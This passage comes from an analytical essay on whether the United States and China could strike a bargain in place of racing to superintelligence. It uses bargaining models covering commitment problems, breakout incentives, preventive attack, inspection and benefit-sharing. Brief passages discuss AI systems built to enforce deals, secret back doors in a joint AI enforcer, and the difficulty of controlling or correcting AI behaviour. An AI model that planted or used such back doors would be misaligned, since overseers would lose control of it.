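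All these measures leave out things that would matter in a race to superintelligence. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Comparisons of open-weight models also exclude any better, unreleased Chinese models. And a laggard can catch up partly by copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If this is true, Kimi's scores show that Moonshot can follow closely, but not that it could take the lead.

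The odds of winning depend on how much a lead of a few months matters as well as on the size of the gap, so even a perfect measure of the gap would not be enough to calculate them. Suppose the American chance of winning follows the formula from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with the lead and the technological uncertainty, *σ*, both measured in months. If *σ* is six, an illustrative figure, an eight-month lead gives the United States a 79% chance and a three-month lead gives it 62%. Washington might believe its lead is eight months while Beijing believes it is three, and so puts China's chance at 38%. Risk-neutral governments would then demand about 11,700 units between them and fail to agree. If both were cautious, Washington would demand about 1,460 units and Beijing about 32, leaving 85% of the prize to bargain over. If *σ* were only two, the same beliefs about the gap would leave cautious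 governments 15%, mostly because Washington would be 98% sure of winning.

### Using the disagreement

A disagreement that the two sides can't resolve may even help them reach a deal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who are about to share a cake they have not yet seen. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. An even split is worth 20 to each. But if Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects

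0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Both prefer this bet, although neither cares what colour the cake is.

The paper proves that any agreement that can't be improved for one party without harming the other must, as events unfold, shift priority towards the party whose beliefs predicted them better. The agreement multiplies the weight on each party's interests by the probability that party had given to what happened. If the parties share the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed.

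Suppose the United States and China each think that some future event has a 70% chance of going their way. If both have logarithmic utility and start with equal weights, the best agreement gives 7,000 units to the side that proves right and 3,000 to the other. Each side values this at

7,000^0.7 × 3,000^0.3 ≈ 5,430

units, compared with 5,000 for a fixed even split. Cautious governments should not stake everything as Alice and Bob do, since an all-or-nothing bet would be worth no more to them than the race, which is 631 units.

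Risk-neutral governments would stake the whole prize on being right, which can make a deal possible when no fixed division would work. With a 15% chance of ruin, each would value the race at 0.85 × 7,000, or 5,950 units, so no fixed division of the 7,000 could satisfy both. If they agreed to develop AI together without that danger and to give the whole prize to the side that proved right, each would value the agreement at 7,000.

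The two countries would have to choose carefully what to bet on. Alice can't change the color of the cake, but countries that bet on whose models will be ahead in 2028 would have a new reason to race. It would be safer to bet on a question behind their disagreement whose answer neither can easily change. For example, they could bet on whether progress will depend more on computing capacity, where the United States leads, or on efficient design, which Zhang considers a Chinese strength. But it would be hard to write a test that both accepted.

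Secrets are a more serious difficulty, because Critch and Russell assume that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If China suspects that American confidence comes from a hidden breakthrough, it should refuse the bet. Such agreements therefore suit honest differences of judgement better than the private information that worries Fearon. They could still help expose a bluff. A government that claimed a 70% chance of winning but privately believed it was 50% would value the 7,000–3,000 bet at only about 4,580 units, so it should prefer the fixed split.

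Critch and Russell add that such a contract works only if both parties are still willing to honour it after they learn who won the bet. If the event also reveals which side is stronger, that side will be owed 7,000 units instead of 5,000, so it will have less to gain by breaking the agreement.

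## Why would the side that pulls ahead keep its promise?

A deal signed today divides wealth that will mostly arrive later, when one side may be much stronger than the other. This creates the commitment problem Fearon described, in which the stronger side can't bind itself to keep its word. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell worked out how large a change in power has to be to ruin a deal.

### When power shifts too fast

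Suppose the United States and China have 10,000 units to divide, 1,000 that exist today and 9,000 that will arrive later. Both states are risk-neutral. A war would destroy a tenth of whatever they had left to divide, and the winner would take the rest. The United States has an even chance of winning a war today and would have a 90% chance later.

| | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Units left to divide | 10,000 | 9,000 |
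| American chance of winning a war | 50% | 90% |
| What the United States can expect from war | 4,500 | 7,290 |
| What China can expect from war | 4,500 | 810 |

The United States must offer China at least 4,500 units to stop it from attacking today. It can hand over all 1,000 units that exist now, but the rest would have to come later. By then the United States will be able to get 7,290 units by fighting, so it won't settle for less, even if it has signed a deal that promises China more. That leaves at most 1,710 units for China later. The largest offer China can believe is therefore 2,710 units, and since this is less than 4,500, China attacks.

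In general, let *B* be everything the two sides have to divide, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and the declining side can expect from war. If both care about the future as much as the present, a deal fails when

*M*₁(later) − *M*₁(today) > *B* − [*M*₁(today) + *M*₂(today)]

The left side is the rising state's gain in power, here 2,790 units, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding war today, 1,000 units. If the American chance of winning rose only to 67%, the gain in power would be about 930 units, less than the surplus, and a deal could hold. A deal could also hold at 90% if the United States could hand over about 3,200 units before the shift instead of 1,000.

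Even if China expects no war later, it attacks now to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once the United States is stronger. The United States could then demand new terms, and China would accept any that left it more than the 810 units it could expect from fighting. An American promise never to start a war would not remove China's fear of those terms.

Better information would not remove this problem either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him.

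Caution helps more, because an attack is also a gamble. If defeat would leave China with 1 unit, a China with logarithmic utility should value an attack today at only about 95 units. It would therefore accept even the poor terms it expects later, and would attack only if it expected those terms to leave it with almost nothing, which a decisive strategic advantage would let the leader impose.

### Why not give up some power in advance?

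The United States also loses from this war. It expects 4,500 units from fighting, and would rather give China 4,500 and keep 5,500 if China could believe the offer. Chadefaux (2011) therefore asks in *Bargaining over power* why a rising state doesn't limit its own future strength.

In his model, two states bargain over territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. They never fight, however large or sudden the shift in power would otherwise have been. In the example above, the United States could restrict its own growth so that its later chance of winning rose no higher than 67%. It could then credibly offer China about 4,570 units, slightly more than China expects from an attack.

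States have limited their own power to avoid war. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority to make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". Chadefaux suspects that states often hold back without any negotiation, which would leave little trace in the historical record.

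He also explains that the remedy can fail because states cannot easily give away knowledge, training or morale. A country that closes a data centre still knows how to train a better model, and it can't take back know-how it has shared.

Power can also shift in large steps, as when a country gets its first nuclear weapon. A concession may then be either too small to reassure the declining state or so large that it endangers the rising state. Handing over a finished AI system might create this problem. Powell finds that concessions that strengthen a rival gradually need not cause a war. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, a single concession becomes dangerous when it raises the rival's chance of winning by 11 percentage points or more. Transferring chips in small batches would be safer than transferring them all at once.

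A deal is hardest to sustain when the same resources produce both wealth and power, as they do in AI. A data centre used to design weapons can also be used to design medicines, so limiting it means giving up some of the benefits that made a deal attractive. Chadefaux shows that war can occur in this case if the rising state cares much less about the future than its rival does, because it will not make a large sacrifice now for peace later.

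### How sure must a cheat be?

A deal that survives the shift in power still has to survive a breakout, in which one side secretly builds AI that would let it take everything. Suppose that success brings 10,000 units and failure leaves the cheat with 1. If *q* is the chance of success and *s* is the state's share under the deal, a state with logarithmic utility will cheat when

4*q* > log *s*

| Share under the deal | Chance of success needed with logarithmic utility | Chance needed if risk-neutral |
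|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 50% |
| 9,000 | 99% | 90% |

A risk-neutral state with half the prize will break the deal as soon as its chance of winning the race exceeds 50%. A cautious state will wait until its chance is about 92%, so an even split agreed when the odds were even could survive a large shift in power. A generous share gives a cautious state more reason to keep the deal, since one with only 1,000 units will break it once its chance of winning reaches 75%.

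A deal can hold only if each side's share reflects its power to break out, meaning its chance of success if it moves first. That chance can differ from its chance of winning an open race, and the two sides' chances of breaking out need not add up to 100%, because each assumes that a different side moves first. If both have a 90% chance, each needs 3,981 units and a deal is possible, but at 93% each needs about 5,250 and no division will hold.

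No division of the prize can restrain a state that is certain to win, because it would accept nothing less than all of it. Risk aversion no longer gives it a reason to share, since it faces no risk.

These thresholds also depend on failure being terrible. If a cautious state lost only 1,000 of its 5,000 units in a failed breakout, it would try one with a 24% chance of success. If it lost nothing, it would try one with any chance of success. Enforcement can therefore work by making a breakout less likely to succeed or by increasing what a state loses if it fails.

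### Would either side attack first?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive attack, meaning an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

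The two-period example gives one reason why this could be so. Suppose the United States has a monopoly and a 90% chance of winning a war today, but only a 50% chance once China catches up. A risk-neutral United States expects 8,100 units from attacking now, while China can credibly offer it only 5,950, so it attacks. Now suppose the United States is pulling further ahead and will soon be certain to win any war. China has a 10% chance of winning today, so it expects just 900 units from attacking, and the United States can credibly offer it up to 1,900 to stay at peace. A monopolist has more to lose from a shift in power and a better chance of preventing it. But in the first case, a United States with logarithmic utility would value its attack at only about 3,620 units, so it would take China's offer of 5,950.

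RAND published a version of the same study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that it lists four things that matter: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival, which is the fear in Powell's model, as well as war.

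According to the study, the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark concludes that explaining the full power of AGI to governments might make them more likely to attack.

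Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert such attacks. In the original example, China attacks because it expects 4,500 units from war and at most 2,710 from peace. A defender can lower what China expects from war or raise what it expects from peace.

The first approach is to protect and preempt. A country can hide, harden or duplicate its data centres so that an attack seems unlikely to work. In the example, these measures would have to cut the chance that China's attack succeeds from 50% to about 30%. They are expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. A country can also strike its rival's weapons first, but that could start the war the approach is meant to avoid. Frelinger and Mueller favour resilience and ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons over limits on AI progress.

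A country can also threaten to retaliate against sabotage. Here the threatened loss to China would have to be about 1,800 units. Destroying China's AI projects in return might not be enough, because a country that is behind could gladly lose its own weaker projects if that meant destroying its rival's stronger ones. Threats also do little to deter sabotage that nobody can trace.

Finally, a country can reassure and reward its rival by sharing technology or being open about its plans. These steps would have to make peace worth about 1,800 units more to China. Mueller expects rewards to work best if they continue only while the other side behaves well. He considers this approach hard to use between Washington and Beijing at present, but it is the only one of the three that improves the later peace terms China fears.

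The approaches can conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centres while leaving them exposed to reassure a rival, and technology it shares may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore recommends starting with measures that threaten nobody, such as getting better at tracing sabotage.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could reassure its rivals even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest call threatening another country's survival "trampling", and refraining from it "restraint". They argue that restraint deserves to be weighed against other ways of preventing a war, without claiming that it is the best one. Its purpose would be to benefit the United States, since preventing a war with a powerful rival may be worth more than keeping the option of trampling that rival.

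Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The United States would be far stronger by the time it had to keep the promise, so penalties that matter today might no longer matter. Its intentions could also change, either because new people took office or because the same people wanted more once they had the power to take it.

Making a large sacrifice as a show of good faith would not solve this. An aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a restrained one, because it plans to take everything later. It would make the same sacrifice, so a rival could not tell the two apart. A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its word is more useful, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from doing so. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary,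 and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

One alternative is escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and keeps or destroys them if the United States breaks its promise. Suppose the United States has 5,000 units under a deal and a 95% chance of a successful breakout. With logarithmic utility, it would keep its promise if cheating meant forfeiting about 2,170 of the 10,000 units it could win. The forfeit would have to be about 4,740 units if the United States were risk-neutral, and 5,000 if it were certain of success, whatever its attitude to risk.

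Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which the United States could keep in a country it doesn't control and operate remotely. An aggressive United States might seize them, so the holder would have to be ready to destroy them quickly. It is also hard to imagine Congress agreeing to place such a large part of America's future wealth under foreign control.

The measures available sooner are weaker. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike and tighten the rules on covert action. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest think no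 single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

They conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to trample them. Restraint becomes more feasible if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would want to trample them. It might also need to last only until a rival caught up.

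In the running example, these doubts could decide whether China attacks. Suppose China has logarithmic utility, gets 5,000 units under a deal, would be left with 1 if trampled, and values an attack today at 95. It should attack only if it sees more than a 47% chance of being trampled. If it gives each of the three possibilities an 80% chance, the combined chance of being trampled is 51%, and it attacks. If restraint measures lower only the last possibility from 80% to 70%, the combined chance falls to 45%, and China keeps the peace. A risk-neutral China would attack if the chance were above 10%, so it would need much stronger reassurance.

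### What could enforce a deal?

Forethought considers several ways for great powers to enforce a deal themselves. The most familiar is balanced growth, in which both sides expand in proportion and each answers the other's small violations with limited retaliation. This makes the deal more like a long series of small exchanges, where cheating on one gains little and puts all the later ones at risk.

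The deal can hold only if each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities, and both care enough about the future. It breaks down if a single violation can be decisive, or if one side can build the necessary technology in secret. The Cold War superpowers faced a similar problem and limited missile defences as well as missiles, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

The cost of staying on guard could also undermine balanced growth. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government", as Powell recounts. If an even split gives a risk-neutral state 5,000 units and it expects 4,500 from war, it should abandon the split once guarding its share costs more than 500. A state with logarithmic utility could spend about 4,900 on guarding its share and still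 prefer peace.

Forethought also suggests agreeing for a limited period, such as 20 years, and then negotiating again. This would limit the damage from a badly judged deal. But both sides might race for a stronger position as the deal neared its end, and whoever was ahead by then could demand most of the gains in the next one.

#### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of balance, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would be able to disable its rivals' AI projects, and would do so if a rival tried to gain sole control of superintelligence. This requires each side to find its rivals' main projects and tell when one is getting dangerously close to superintelligence. Judging how close a project is would be harder than finding it, because satellite images don't reveal its algorithms.

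The threat also has to be very reliable, because a state whose project has been disabled may lose little else. If a cautious state would lose 1,000 of its 5,000 units to sabotage, the threat deters a breakout only if the sabotage is at least 76% likely to succeed. A rival with a growing lead in AI might also get better at hiding and defending its projects, which would weaken the threat when it was most needed.

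Either side might also be tempted to strike first. Suppose each side would have a 60% chance of winning a conflict if it struck first and a 40% chance if the other side did, and that the conflict would destroy a tenth of the prize. By Powell's reasoning, a risk-neutral state would then need at least 54% of the prize to hold back. Both sides can't get that much, so each would have a reason to strike before the other did.

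*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Resilience conflicts with mutual malfunction, because a rival can't stop a project that can survive sabotage. Mueller adds that American AI would be hard to keep deliberately vulnerable, because the industry is large, mostly privately owned and has many duplicate facilities. Mutual malfunction looks like a poor basis for a lasting deal, although the fear of sabotage might discourage a sudden bid for dominance while the two sides negotiate.

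#### AI systems that bind their owners

A state could also give an AI system the power to punish violations, including the state's own. Forethought imagines systems that would retaliate against a cheating rival even when retaliation no longer served a purpose, or would damage their owner's assets if the owner cheated. Patell and Guest describe similar devices, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres after an American first strike, and weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack.

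The rival would have to verify that the system worked as described, that nobody had altered it since, and that its owner had no powerful AI or weapons outside the system's control. Each side would have a reason to look for ways to fool the system. A false alarm could destroy valuable assets or start a war. The restrictions would also have to carry over to every later generation of AI, and developers can't yet reliably control how their current models behave. Making an AI system's rules permanent is also dangerous, because people might need to correct a mistake in them.

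A simpler restriction would be easier to trust. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace. This requires only tracking the missile's location, whereas limiting a weapon to self-defence requires determining who attacked first.

#### A jointly built enforcer

The most ambitious idea is for the United States and China to build a separate military force, run by jointly designed AI systems, to uphold the deal against either of them. In the past, any such force would have been worth capturing. Forethought argues that these AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

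That is optimistic, given how hard it is to control AI behaviour today. Both sides would need to inspect the system's training and every later update, and to know that neither side had a hidden force that could defeat the system. A secret back door would give whoever built it control of the most powerful army in the world.

In a less extreme version, the two countries would merge some of their activities, as European states gradually did with trade policy and currency. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI jointly. Joint development would make it harder for either side to pull ahead, though one could still copy the joint system and continue in secret.

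Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because states could combine several. It also points out that a deal can be worth making without a guarantee that it will hold. If each side is equally likely to win the race, a state with logarithmic utility that never intends to cheat should prefer an even split unless it sees more than a 46% chance that its rival will betray it and leave it with 1 unit. A risk-neutral state in the same position would prefer the race if it saw any chance of betrayal.

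## What would a deal have to contain?

Negotiators could put four questions to any draft agreement:

- Does each side get more than the race is worth to it?
- Would either side gain by cheating?
- Can each side see whether the other is complying?
- Will the people who have to approve the deal accept it?

A state can have good reason to accept a deal but little reason to keep it. At even odds, a cautious state should be willing to accept little more than 100 units, but it would have much more reason to keep a deal that gave it 5,000. Negotiators should therefore aim well above the minimum a state would accept.

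Approval can also be harder to get than a leader's signature. A treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block it. If those 34 were risk-neutral and gave the United States a 70% chance of winning, they would reject any American share below 7,000 units, although a cautious president with the same estimate would accept 631. A cautious China that saw even odds could still agree, since it would need only 100. But if a similar group of sceptics in Beijing had a veto, no division would satisfy both sides. A president can bypass the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it, which gives China less reason to rely on it.

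### Can anyone divide dominance?

Fearon listed a prize that cannot be divided as one possible reason for war. Dominance looks like such a prize because the United States and China cannot each dominate the other, but both can be safe from domination. A deal would rule out dominance by either country and divide the resources that dominance would have brought.

A state that wants dominance for its own sake loses something under such a deal, however large its share. Suppose dominance adds *b* points of utility to the 4 points that a winner gets from its resources. At even odds the race is then worth 2 + *b*/2, and an even split is better as long as *b* is below 3.4. A state would refuse the split only if it valued dominance more than a 2,500-fold increase in its own resources. A frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning would refuse an even split and hold out for a larger share if it valued dominance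 more than a 29% increase in resources.

Income is the simplest thing for the two sides to share, because they can split it in any ratio. But the laggard receives it only as long as the leader keeps paying. Computing capacity is harder to take back once it is on the laggard's territory, and it brings power as well as wealth. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much of it as China. If he is right, splitting today's stock evenly would mean handing over three-sevenths of American capacity. Letting China catch up through new construction would be slower but easier to accept.

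Territory in space could become valuable if AI makes it cheap to build there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim any of it, so two powers could not lawfully divide it between themselves. A fair division would also be hard to work out because nobody knows what a particular asteroid will be worth, but a procedure from the law of the sea could help. An applicant to mine the international seabed marks out two areas that it considers equally valuable, and the International Seabed Authority picks one to reserve, mainly for developing countries. One power could likewise draw a line through the solar system and let the other choose a side. This would produce a fair division, but it would not stop whoever got there first from taking both parts.

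Dividing the votes in a joint project does not divide power in the same proportion. If the United States has 60% of the votes and China 40%, a simple majority rule gives the United States complete control. A two-thirds rule gives each a veto, as an even split of the votes would. Power can be divided more finely only if other countries join. If the two powers have 40% each and a group of other countries has 20%, any two of the three can outvote the third under a simple majority rule.

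Each side could also promise not to interfere in how the other governs itself. This guarantee of autonomy matters most to a state that cares above all about survival. The other side gives up little by offering it, unless that side wants to spread its ideology. The guarantee brings no income, so a state that wants to grow would ask for more.

### Technology in return for restraint

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and in return could get help with civilian nuclear energy. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a similar bargain for AI. The leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology.

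The paper's main argument is that the leader should share knowledge rather than money. Suppose China has a 30% chance of winning and loses 10 percentage points for every year it stays out of the race. The least it would accept in a deal falls from 16 units to 6, then to 2.5, and finally to the 1 unit that a loser keeps. By the third year, the United States has no reason to go on paying. China can foresee this, so it won't accept a promise of yearly payments. A single large payment also fails, because China could take the money and keep racing. But if the United States shares enough technology to keep China's chance at 30%, China can always go back to racing, which gives the United States a continuing reason to keep its word.

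Sharing research also saves the laggard money, because it doesn't have to rediscover what the leader already knows. It can avoid the leader's mistakes too, since the leader has already tested what it shares. The two sides could agree to hand over all research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

Whether a deal is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If early AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far behind to stay out of the race. But when early advances are valuable and a lot depends on finishing first, a deal requires the laggard to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. The present situation seems closer to the second case, since AI already makes a lot of money and both governments consider it very important.

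Stafford and Trager also show that the bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They note that a leader can usually hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it, which makes hiding expensive. This is reassuring in the early years of a race, but a government that expected to win everything within months would gladly give up a few months of sales. Its rival's threat to resume racing would also stop deterring it once it had a decisive strategic advantage, so sharing technology can sustain a deal only until then.

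The nuclear precedent is encouraging in some ways. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them, although the protection of nuclear-armed allies also mattered. Critics worry that the same assistance spread weapons technology. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful purposes.

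AI makes this problem worse because a general system that can design medicines may also be able to help build its successor, whereas a power station and a bomb are different objects. The leader could instead offer narrow systems for medicine or logistics, which are safer to share but would do less to keep the laggard competitive. China would also have to take the role of the countries without nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see why a great power would agree to that permanently.

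### Paying, investing or building together

Benefit-sharing ranges from money and energy projects to supervised use of the leader's best models. Only some of these would change the balance of power. A leader that offers its models over the internet can cut off access at any time, but it can't take back a model it has handed over. The features that make a benefit safe to give also make it easy to withdraw, so the recipient has to worry about losing it.

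The less likely a country is to win the race, the less it needs to trust a rival's promise to share the benefits. Suppose the United States promises China 1,000 units, and China would be left with 1 if the promise failed. If China has logarithmic utility and only a 10% chance of winning, it should accept if it thinks the United States is more than 13% likely to keep its word. With a 50% chance of winning, that threshold rises to 67%. Benefit-sharing therefore suits a country that is far behind, and might also suit smaller countries with no real chance of winning.

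Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025 that investors from any country should be able to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Foreigners would then have a stake in the result without any treaty that divided the world's resources. The effect could be large. Suppose the winning country's AI companies earn the whole 10,000 units and investors from the losing country own a fifth of them. The winner gets 8,000 units and the loser 2,000, so at even odds each country values the race at

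√(8,000 × 2,000) = 4,000

units instead of 100. Winning would leave a country four times as rich as losing, rather than 10,000 times, so there would be much less reason to cut corners on safety.

All of this depends on the winner respecting foreigners' property. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and a government with a decisive strategic advantage could go further and confiscate the shares. Security officials in both capitals would also object to letting the rival's investors buy shares in their leading AI companies. Still, shareholding uses laws and markets that already exist, and it could grow gradually.

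A joint project, like the one Goldstein and Salib propose, would go further. Each side could watch the other's scientists at work, so neither would have to guess who was ahead. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested as a model Intelsat, an international organisation that began in 1964 with the United States as its dominant member and ran a worldwide satellite network. Later rules tied votes to each member's use of the satellites but capped any one member at 40%. The precedent is weaker for rivals than for allies, because the Soviet Union stayed out for most of the Cold War and set up its own network. The countries in a joint AGI project would also need to decide where to put the computers, since the host could seize them. Each country could host half.

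A mutual pause is the easiest proposal to describe, but it gives the two sides the least to share. A permanent pause would leave each side with its present 10 units, which is worse than racing at even odds unless both greatly fear a disaster. A temporary pause makes more sense if the two sides use it to negotiate something better. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their companies' work in September 2026. Dario Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Companies can evidently slow down without a treaty, but Amodei's warning shows how hard it could be to keep doing so if their rivals don't.

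| Proposal | Does it beat the race? | How a party could cheat | Who might block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology for restraint | Yes, for a laggard that can still win | Hide discoveries, or continue in secret | Beijing, if it must stay second |
| Benefit-sharing | Yes, if the laggard trusts the leader enough | Stop paying or cut off access | Voters who dislike paying a rival |
| Foreign shareholding | Yes, if the winner respects property | Confiscate the shares | Security officials |
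| Joint project | Yes, if each side has a real say | Copy the system and leave | Armed forces and companies |
| Mutual pause | Only if both greatly fear disaster | Train models in secret | Whoever is ahead |

The proposals would work better together. Cross-shareholding could start soon and make losing less terrible. Technology-sharing could keep the trailing side competitive while both sides developed the inspections that a joint project would need.

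### Could inspectors see enough?

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have distinctive infrastructure with few other uses, but the same AI system can often serve a hospital or an army, and AI is spreading through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones would learn the host country's military and commercial secrets. A government would therefore refuse such inspections or accept only ones too shallow to be useful.

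One proposal is to make military AI look different from civilian AI. A group of leading countries and companies, called an "AI cartel", would require features that inspectors could check, such as special hardware or watermarks. Companies would have reasons to join, including better-paid government contracts and access to markets closed to outsiders.

This could make ordinary military AI easier to control, but it doesn't deal well with a race to superintelligence. A company could train a superintelligence in a civilian data centre for civilian purposes, and its government could take it over the next day, so inspectors need to know how capable a system is, whatever its official use.

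*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a way to learn more without exposing secrets. A small extra processor, sealed in with each AI chip, would check the chip's use and produce evidence that others can trust. For example, it might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing anything about the model.

The two powers would not need to trust each other's engineers. Each could design and make its own version of the extra processor, and the chip would lock if the two versions produced different results. The report suggests that including both versions might raise the cost of these security measures from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. Each side could also make the sealed casing for the other side's chips, since it would want a casing the other could not open.

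Factories would need watching too. The report proposes that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The chance that sampling would detect compromised devices is over 99% if there are 5,000 of them, but only about 10% if there are 100 and 0.1% if there is one. Sampling would therefore be likely to catch a country that wanted to train a large model in secret, but unlikely to catch a thief, who might need only one compromised device to smuggle a finished model out of the system. Other checks, such as tests on every device and random deliveries to customers, would catch some of what sampling missed.

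The larger gap is that a country could hide existing chips from inspectors or make new ones in secret. A few shared suppliers would be easier to supervise than two separate industries, but the trend is towards separate industries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy, as it tried to build up its own supply. American export controls may slow China down, but they also push it towards factories that inspectors would find harder to enter.

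How reliably inspections must detect cheating depends on the penalty. As with the threat of sabotage, a mild penalty deters only if discovery is very likely, but even a small chance of discovery could deter a cautious state that would lose nearly everything if caught.

Vaynman and Volpe seem right about traditional inspections. Hardware offers the best way out of the dead zone, but it needs years of joint work, and the rivals may not have that long. According to the flexible-hardware report, engineers could deploy a basic version fairly quickly, but reaching a very high level of assurance would take time. An early deal might have to rely on the basic version, backed by spies and satellites.

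### How long should it last?

A deal with a fixed term gives each side a reason to strengthen its position just before the term expires, but renegotiating in stages would weaken that incentive. Under Nash's bargaining rule, each extra percentage point in a side's chance of winning is worth about 95 units. If the whole division were renegotiated after 20 years, a side that raised its chance by one point just before the deadline would gain the full 95. If a twentieth were renegotiated every year, a temporary one-point increase would be worth about 5 units. A lasting increase would still improve a side's share over time, so staged renegotiation would remove the rush before the deadline but still leave each side with a reason to get stronger.

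The parties also need to decide what happens if they can't agree on new terms. If the old terms lapse by default, the side that is ahead can threaten to let that happen, but if they continue, the side that is behind can refuse any change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, but a member can still leave on three months' notice. For AI, three months could be one country's entire lead over the other, so a deal would need a much longer notice period, with inspections throughout.

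Critics of early deals object that governments would be making choices for the distant future that they don't yet understand. Forethought says many people hold the view that long-lasting agreements should wait until we know much more about the world after an intelligence explosion and have reflected on our values. It replies that some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. Forethought also admits that the high stakes make a rash agreement more harmful.

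A deal can be valuable without covering everything. Forethought mentions limiting one to certain kinds of resources. Suppose the two sides guarantee each other a quarter of the prize and leave the other half to whoever wins. The winner gets 7,500 units and the loser 2,500. A cautious state with even odds of winning should value that at about 4,330 units, most of the 5,000 it would get from a full and permanent even split. If they guarantee each other only 5%, the figure is about 2,180 units, still more than 20 times the value of an all-out race. So governments could agree on a minimum early and postpone the rest, provided the winner could not later take back the minimum.

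The two sides could also agree on the size of each share without deciding its use. For example, a deal could give each side half the asteroids without specifying what to build on them. They could also list in advance the events that would void the deal, such as the discovery that the prize was far smaller than both had assumed.

A deal could also lock in the governments that sign it, which is a harder problem. A guarantee of autonomy would protect the Chinese Communist Party from outside pressure, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to protect dictators from their own people. Forethought replies that one power in control of everything would be worse, because nobody could leave, while two systems would let people compare them. This argument is good only if people can move between the two systems, so a deal based on it would include a right to emigrate, which Beijing might well refuse.

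### What happens to everyone else?

Forethought says that voluntary deals improve both parties' prospects and that "nobody else is hurt", but the second claim is doubtful for a deal between the world's two strongest countries. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the newly discovered lands outside Europe between them. The agreement kept the peace between the two fairly well, but they did not consult the people who lived in those lands.

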